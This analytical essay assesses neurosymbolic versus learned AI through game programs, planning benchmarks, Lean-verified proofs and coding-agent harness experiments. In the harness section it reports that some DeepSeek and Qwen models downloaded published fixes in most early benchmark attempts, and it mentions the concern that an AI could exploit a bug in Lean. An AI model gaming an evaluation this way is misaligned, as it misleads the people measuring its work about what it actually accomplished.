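Marcus listed what DeepMind's designers had built into the AlphaGo family of programs, and in his reply of January 2018 he also called the programs "a deeply structured hybrid", because tree search is a traditional symbolic technique. He pointed out that each trained program could play only one game on one size of board. A person who plays Go can say whether the position is symmetrical, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game.

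He wrote that DeepMind was "unlikely to achieve the same level of success" if it took out more of the human knowledge. He also predicted that a system for both Atari games and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems had.

DeepMind had already removed one of the items Marcus listed, the use of the Go board's symmetry. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from one. AlphaZero did not do this, even in Go, and won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

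A bigger test came in 2019 with MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero's search used a learned model instead:

s₀ = h(observations)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

One network, h, turns the recent board positions or screens into a vector. Another, g, takes a vector and a move and predicts the next vector and any reward. The third does the same job as AlphaZero's network. Training requires only that the vectors lead to correct predictions of moves, results and rewards, not that they reproduce the board.

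MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus's first prediction was therefore wrong about the rules, and his second also looks wrong, since MuZero played both kinds of game with less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero had. But a simulator still supplied the legal moves in the actual position, and people still designed the networks and trained a separate copy for each game. MuZero is good evidence that a system can learn the model it plans with, but not that it can learn to plan, because people wrote the search.

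### Removing the search

Search added a great deal to these programs' strength. Chess and Go players compare strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points predicts about ten wins for every loss. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a better network could play chess without search. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, they took ten million human games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in the positions for a twentieth of a second. They then trained a Transformer with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. To play, the program uses the network to estimate the value of each legal move and picks the highest, without looking at any reply.

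It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It did less well against other programs:

| Player | Rating in the researchers' tournament |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network, choosing moves directly | 1,620 |
| AlphaZero's network, comparing the values of positions | 1,853 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulated continuations per move | 2,502 |
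| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per judgement | 2,706 |

In 2017, Darwiche left open whether a single function fitted to examples could play as well as a program that searches. In chess, such a function can beat nearly all people but still loses to programs that search.

The network's skill also depended on search. It learned from about 15 billion judgements, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish some 24 years to produce. When every good move was winning, the network sometimes moved aimlessly without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the moves. A machine can therefore play without searching if it has learned from the results of another program's search. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model that had learned chess only from text, was rated about 1,750 against other programs, roughly the level of a club player.

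Networks like these may learn some search of their own. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe could read the player's move after the immediate one from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. Interfering with those numbers made the network choose its immediate move less well, so it was using them. The network was looking a few moves ahead along one line, which is much less than a tree search does.

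The results from games can support either side because people classify search differently. Sutton and Marcus agree about how AlphaZero works, but Sutton counts search, with learning, as one of the two general methods that scale, while Marcus counts it as symbol manipulation.

### Language models against planners

A program can learn a board game by playing it millions of times, but a planner has to solve a problem without practice. Geffner doubted that learners could do this unless they had experience of related problems. Researchers have since tested this by giving language models the same written problem descriptions that planners use.

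To test whether a model reasons from the description or remembers similar problems, researchers disguise the names of actions and objects. For example, "pick up" might become "vortl" and "block" might become "quiz7". The conditions and effects of each action stay the same, so a planner's performance does not change, though a person would find the disguised version much harder.

The early results favoured Geffner. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested models on problems about stacking three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them, but none solved more than 5% when the problems were disguised. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When a problem had no solution, it still produced a plan about half the time.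 The planner Fast Downward solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second on average. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward and found that even the best were not robust and had particular trouble when a plan had to coordinate limited resources.

Newer models have largely closed this gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on eight kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight kinds despite the disguise, so memory may have helped it there. On the other four, it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer disguised tasks than ordinary ones.

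Some of the models' correct plans had more than 200 steps, so they must either make very few errors or catch most of them. But this takes a lot of reasoning. Gemini wrote much more of it on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Geffner's remark may still be true if experience of "related" problems includes all of a language model's training. But it no longer separates learners from solvers in the way he intended, because a system with that much experience can handle unfamiliar problems. Planners still use far less computation on problems of this size, and any plan they return is correct for the description they were given. Many can also show that no plan exists.

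### Language models that write for a solver

A language model can also write the input for a separate planning program, which then finds the plan. In *LLM+P* (2023), Bo Liu and colleagues had people write down the possible actions. A language model then translated each task from ordinary English into the planner's format, and the planner solved it. The same year, Lin Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions of the actions as well. Its drafts contained errors, but after corrections a planner used them to solve 48 difficult household and logistics tasks.

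A language model can also write the hints that guide a planner. For a lift that has to deliver passengers, a useful hint is to count two remaining actions for each person still waiting (getting in and getting out) and one for each person already inside. With three people waiting and one inside, at least seven actions remain, not counting the lift's movements. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp (2025) asked language models to write several such hints as Python code for each kind of problem, tested them on small practice tasks and kept the best. With these hints, a plain planner solved many more new tasks than it did with the best general-purpose hints, which a planner computes automatically. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) instead uses a language model to help divide a large problem into smaller ones for the planner.

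Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at DeepMind (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model read a game's rules and some sample play and write a program that simulates the game. A tree search like AlphaZero's then chose moves by running the program. They tested this on ten games, four of them invented for the test, and in nine it did as well as or better than asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for moves. Marcus had complained that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game and relied on programmers to put them in, a job the language model did here.

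These systems are hybrids by anyone's definition, and they often beat the language model alone, which supports the addition claim. But their builders supplied only a general search procedure and a format. The knowledge of each problem, which had made systems such as Cyc so laborious to build, came from a trained network.

The translation is the weak point. If the network omits the rule that a robot can carry only one parcel at a time, the planner will return a plan that is correct for the description but useless in the warehouse. Guan and colleagues needed corrections to the descriptions for this reason. Lehrach and colleagues could test their simulators against recorded games, but similar records are rarely available for households.

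### Three separate jobs in a proof

Proof is the oldest application of symbolic AI. It allows a finer comparison because it involves three jobs that different systems can do: finding an argument, writing it in a formal language, and checking that every step follows.

Lean is a formal language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the first command unpacks the assumptions into a = 2k and b = 2m. The second supplies k + m as the number whose double is a + b, and the third has Lean confirm that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Choosing k + m is the only step that takes thought, and a hard proof may have thousands of such steps, each with endless wrong options. Checking a proof takes no insight, because Lean's core, called the kernel, applies a short list of logical rules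 and rejects any proof that breaks one.

### From deduction engines to ordinary language

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024 as *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, used a hand-built engine for most of the reasoning. The engine started from the facts in a problem and applied rules of geometry and algebra until it reached the conclusion or ran out of new facts. Many proofs need an extra point or line that the problem does not mention. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and compare the two halves. When the engine got stuck, a small language model suggested a point, and the engine tried again.

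Trinh and colleagues trained the language model on 100 million examples that the engine had produced from random diagrams. They tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The engine alone solved 14. With hand-written rules for adding points it solved 18, and with the language model instead it solved 25, about as many as an average gold medallist. The symbolic engine alone could therefore solve more than half as many problems as the full system, but the language model added 11 to its total, compared with four for the hand-written rules.

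DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean. It treats proving as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved, each move is a Lean command, and the game is won when nothing remains. A network proposes commands and estimates how much of the proof is left, while a tree search explores them. To give it practice problems, another network translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, some of which were mistranslated or false. Lean checked each proof, so the network could not learn from an invalid one.

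At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Marcus saw the result as support for neurosymbolic AI, and he had a good case given the evidence available that summer.

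A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit, and human graders marked the proofs. Neither model used Lean or a geometry engine, so gold-level proof did not require hand-built logic while solving the problems. Harmonic's Aristotle, which did use Lean, also solved five.

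Symbolic tools may still have contributed to the training, as Stockfish did for the chess network. Google said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data, among other things, but did not say how much of that data came from formal systems.

### Research results in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in a plane. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows like n^(1+δ), where δ is a fixed number above zero, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or designed to search through proof strategies.

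In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the equations for how fluids such as air and water flow. According to TVP World, the AI system found a case in which, under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts out smooth develops a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a smooth solution. About 10,000 agents, copies of a language model working on their own, took part. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached the proof after about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

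There is a dispute over credit and over how much the agents found by themselves. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with heavy use of AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of their success. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it says it cannot rule out, "while unlikely", that data derived from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Neither side attributes the discovery to a symbolic prover.

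On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). For example, there are nearly 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis keeps the error of the standard estimate below about 1.1 million.

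This proof relied much more on human guidance than OpenAI's had. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge started in a simpler setting, then directed the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Alpöge credits Claude with an essential suggestion near the end.

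| Result | Who or what found the proof | Who or what wrote it formally | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Symbolic engine, with points from a network | People translated the problem; the engine wrote the steps | The engine's own rules |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Network and tree search, working in Lean | People translated the problem; the network wrote the steps | Lean |
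| OpenAI and Google, 2025 Olympiad | Language models | Nobody | Human graders |
| Erdős's conjecture, May 2026 | Language model | Not needed for the first check | Mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Language-model agents | GPT-6 Astra | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge and Claude | Lean and several other checkers |

Between 2024 and 2026, language models took over finding proofs from systems built around a symbolic engine or search, and the results proved became much harder. This is strong evidence that advanced reasoning can make discoveries without hand-built logic. Networks also took over the formal writing, which people still had to begin in 2024. Ordinary code must have run the 10,000 agents and passed on their messages, but that is different from supplying rules of inference.

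Checking proofs is the one job that became more symbolic. The models of 2026 may be able to find most errors in each other's proofs, but they can still miss one, and a single error is enough to invalidate a proof.

### What the checker contributes

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster made three results public. He had Lean-verified proofs of all three and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Alpöge's proof depended on Lean even more. It is about 17 million lines of Lean code, released without a paper. A written version would have taken more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Referees could not read that in a reasonable time, but one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes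 (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Two of those checkers are formally proven never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. These checks removed most of the worry that the AI had exploited a bug in Lean.

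By coincidence, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person in the ordinary way, appeared on the same day. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Learned systems can therefore help check proofs too, though finding no problems would not have given anyone as much confidence as verification in Lean.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already written and vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A theorem about a concept that Mathlib lacks needs new definitions, and if one of them is wrong, Lean will certify a valid proof of a different statement from the one intended.

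## Do coding agents and tool use show that the combined approach was right?

A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it read files, change them and run commands. Like most programmers, it checks a program by running it rather than by writing a formal proof. When the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked in the spring of 2026, Marcus said that the code vindicated his long campaign for hybrid systems.

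### How a coding agent repairs a fault

Suppose a program crashes whenever it averages an empty list of prices. The harness sends the model a crash report, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model writes a request to search the code for the word "average". The harness recognises the request, runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model then writes requests to read the file that the search found, to insert a line to handle empty lists, and to run the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness passes on the error message and the model tries a different change. The work ends when the model's reply contains no more requests.

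The trained network decides where to look, what has gone wrong, how to fix it and when to stop. Ordinary code carries out its requests and keeps the record. The search program and the tests are ordinary code too, but people wrote them for human programmers.

Harnesses differ greatly in how much they add to the model. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and stops if the record of its work becomes too long for the model to read. Claude Code and its open-source rival OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and condense the record when it gets long. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) put the instructions and tool descriptions at about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

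### Marcus's reading of the leaked code

Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026 by including an internal debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code was that advance and was "NOT a pure LLM". His main evidence was print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line kernel, much of it one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thought Anthropic had realised that language models are too erratic to trust with patterns that have to be right, and had gone back to methods that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon would have recognised. He called this a "massive vindication" for himself and hundreds of other researchers. In a post on X, which TraeAI reproduces, he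 counted "53 symbolic tools, 500,000 lines of symbolic code".

The argument that coding agents support the combined approach is partly right. Program code manipulates symbols, and without it the model could only describe a repair. The cycle of proposing a change, testing it and trying again also resembles the search that Newell and Simon described in 1976. But they thought intelligence lay in choosing well what to try next, and in Claude Code the neural network makes that choice.

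### Is a harness symbolic AI?

An obvious reply to Marcus is that print.ts looks like ordinary software. According to the company blog NineTwoThree, a programmer who went through the 3,167 lines found the loop that runs the agent, along with code for such things as user interruptions. A payroll system may have just as many branches, and it isn't called symbolic AI. The branches in print.ts keep the product running but contain no knowledge of how to find a bug in a program, whereas the rules in an expert system held its expertise.

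The model also writes much of the code that matters during a task, including the commands and repairs, and it may have written the harness. NineTwoThree links print.ts to Anthropic's statements that AI was writing up to 100% of its code, but points out that the company never defined the percentage. Marcus admired the symbolic machinery, although he also called it "a mess". If a language model did write those 486 branches, a trained network produced that machinery, and a supporter of the learning claim could be just as pleased about that as he was.

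The broadest objection is that "neurosymbolic" covers too much if any code around a model is enough to qualify. One reader replied to Marcus that OpenAI had already screened GPT-3's output with simple string matching. By that standard, language models have been neurosymbolic almost from the start, and so is a shop's website that sends customers' questions to a chatbot. Hardly anyone in the dispute opposed neurosymbolic AI in this sense. Using external code also doesn't show whether a model follows explicit rules internally, just as using a spreadsheet doesn't show whether an accountant's brain does.

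Marcus also made the more specific claim that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. Researchers can test this by changing the harness while keeping the same model, and by changing the model while keeping the same harness.

### Changing one part at a time

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in public software projects, 492 of which ran in their set-up. They also repeated identical runs, because a model that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. Earlier comparisons had mostly skipped this step.

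For four of the models, the table gives the number of tasks solved out of the 45 that should take a programmer more than an hour. Where a cell has several numbers, they are the results of repeated runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
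| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Claude Opus 5.5 with only a command line solved more than three times as many of the 45 tasks as the smaller Qwen model did in Claude Code. Changing the harness typically reversed the outcome on 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model reversed it on 26%.

Liu and Han also tested three variants of Claude Code with the older model Claude Opus 5. They removed the editing tools in one test, removed the command line in another, and used a release from a year earlier in the third. Each time, the score stayed within one task of the usual 35 or 36. The result without the command line is especially surprising, since the model should have been unable to run the project's tests. If the harness were the main reason for Claude Code's success, at least one of these changes should have lowered the score noticeably.

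On the easier tasks, Claude Code may have helped Opus 5.5 a little. Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in it than in the other two harnesses, though the true lead could be anything from 0 to 4. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 solved about 93% of all 492 tasks without internet access. Liu and Han had cut off access after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of early attempts.

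Models may also have seen the public repairs during training. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, avoided this by using private code and recent contest problems. Four models in the same neutral harness solved between 19.7% and 54.4% of the tasks. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 from that harness to its developer's own changed the average by only 1.25 points, down for Opus and up for GPT. But Opus scored 9 points lower on repairs and 24 points higher on contest problems in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one. Arjmandi noticed this difference only after seeing the data, so the test needs to be repeated.

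Other benchmarks gave similar results. *SWE-Serve* (2026) uses 53 tasks in software for running AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, and 73.6% and 69.8% respectively in their developers' harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) estimates that the task explains 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. One model, Inkling, was an exception and scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

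### When the harness does matter

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found that the harness had a large effect when a model was limited to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time. Lewis compared two versions of one harness. The first supplied the full conversation in order. The second shortened old results as space ran out and stepped in when the model stalled or repeated itself. With the same model and tasks, the second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. It also helped three other models without adjustment.

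Small omissions in a harness can also lower scores. On the easier SWE-bench tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Liu and Han suspect this happened because OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. They also describe a study in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In all these cases, ordinary code keeps the model from losing its place or its answer. This engineering is valuable, but it is very different from the operations over variables that Marcus wanted to add to the reasoning itself.

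Elaborate harnesses seem to have helped older models more than newer ones. The table below shows scores on SWE-bench Verified. The first three rows come from a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and the last comes from Liu and Han, who used 391 of the easier tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
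| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 |

Newer models may well have learned to do for themselves what the harness used to do for them, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The developers' settings varied, and a model that already solves 93% of the tasks has little room to improve. The developer's harness prevented a slightly larger share of failures for Opus 5.5 (29%) than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23%), although the 29% figure rests on a lead that could be due to chance. The rise in the middle column is more informative. Models in a harness with a single tool went from solving about half of the tasks to more than nine in ten, and the harness can hardly explain that improvement.

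All of these experiments still used some kind of harness, because a model cannot repair a file without a way to edit it. Models also rely on running code during reinforcement learning. So the evidence is against Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code is good, but it is consistent with the more modest point that a language model needs ordinary software around it to do this work.

### What the two sides had predicted

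In 2018 Marcus wrote that other techniques must supplement deep learning "if we are to reach artificial general intelligence". Coding agents can't confirm or refute that, because Marcus and his opponents agree that Claude Code is not general AI. In 2022 he added that a network might learn to be a hybrid, but he thought that existing networks had not. In February 2025 he made a narrower claim in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, arguing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce general AI. That leaves open what better training methods might do.

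His opinion of agents changed faster than his theory did. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" and that neurosymbolic AI was starting to rise. A few months later, he considered a coding agent the greatest advance since the language model, though he thought it was still far from perfect.

Marcus has always counted a wide range of systems as hybrids, including Google Search and the AlphaGo programs, but he has been much stricter about what AI needs. In April 2026 he said that only the first of the four steps in his 2020 programme, hybrid architecture, had been achieved. Coding agents now fix most of the faults in a demanding benchmark, although nobody has built in the explicit models of the world that he had called essential. Their success is harder to reconcile with his programme than the existence of harnesses is with Hinton's views.

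Marcus complains that Hinton wrongly disparaged neurosymbolic research for years. Hinton was dismissive: he compared symbols to the luminiferous aether in 2015 and was still dismissing the research in his 2018 interview with Ford. But he objected to symbols inside the mind, not to symbols as its input and output. A coding agent fits that view quite well, because its network takes in text, computes with vectors and produces commands. Whether those vectors amount to variables and rules is still an open question, and the leaked source code cannot settle it because it contains the harness and not the network.

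Other opponents of symbols look worse in hindsight. LeCun said in 2018 that "exactly zero" of Marcus's recommendations were valuable, but connecting networks to programs that compute exact answers is now routine. If LeCun, Bengio and Hinton meant in 2015 that vectors would replace rule-based software throughout AI systems, they were also wrong. Bengio has changed his position the most. He opposed classical symbol manipulation in his 2019 debate with Marcus, and in 2025 he proposed Scientist AI, a system with readable theories.

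### The argument about cost

Marcus also drew the financial conclusion from Claude Code that adding some symbolic AI can achieve much more than scaling alone. In June 2026 he predicted that the race to amass computing power would eventually stall because of its enormous expense. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that he expected the companies that run the biggest data centres to face small margins and intense competition. The forecast has no date, so no events up to December could count against it. It is also about profits, and low profits would not show that the technology doesn't work.

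The Atlantic took up the theme in July with an essay called "Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster". It argued that language models need ever more computing for each improvement, and that the computing required rises with the square of the amount of text they process. It said generative AI "might be the worst technology ever deployed" by economic and engineering measures. It contrasted this with the older approach of writing down rules of thought, which used far less data and computing, and called it regrettable that projects to combine the two had attracted little money. But one of its examples of a more efficient design, a "tiny recursive model" for logic problems, is a small trained network. A system can therefore be efficient without containing symbols, and one with an elaborate harness can still need a lot of computing.

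The square in the essay's complaint does turn up in coding agents, and here ordinary code makes a real difference. Each step sends the model the whole record again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the instructions take up p tokens, then over n steps the model reads

n · p + 1,000 · n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. With those numbers the formula gives about 7.1 million tokens for Claude Code and 10 million for mini-SWE-agent, although Claude Code's instructions are some twenty times as long. The 1,000 tokens are an invented figure, but Liu and Han also found that the lightest harness used the most tokens with this model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and brought no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three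 harnesses cost within 10% of one another.
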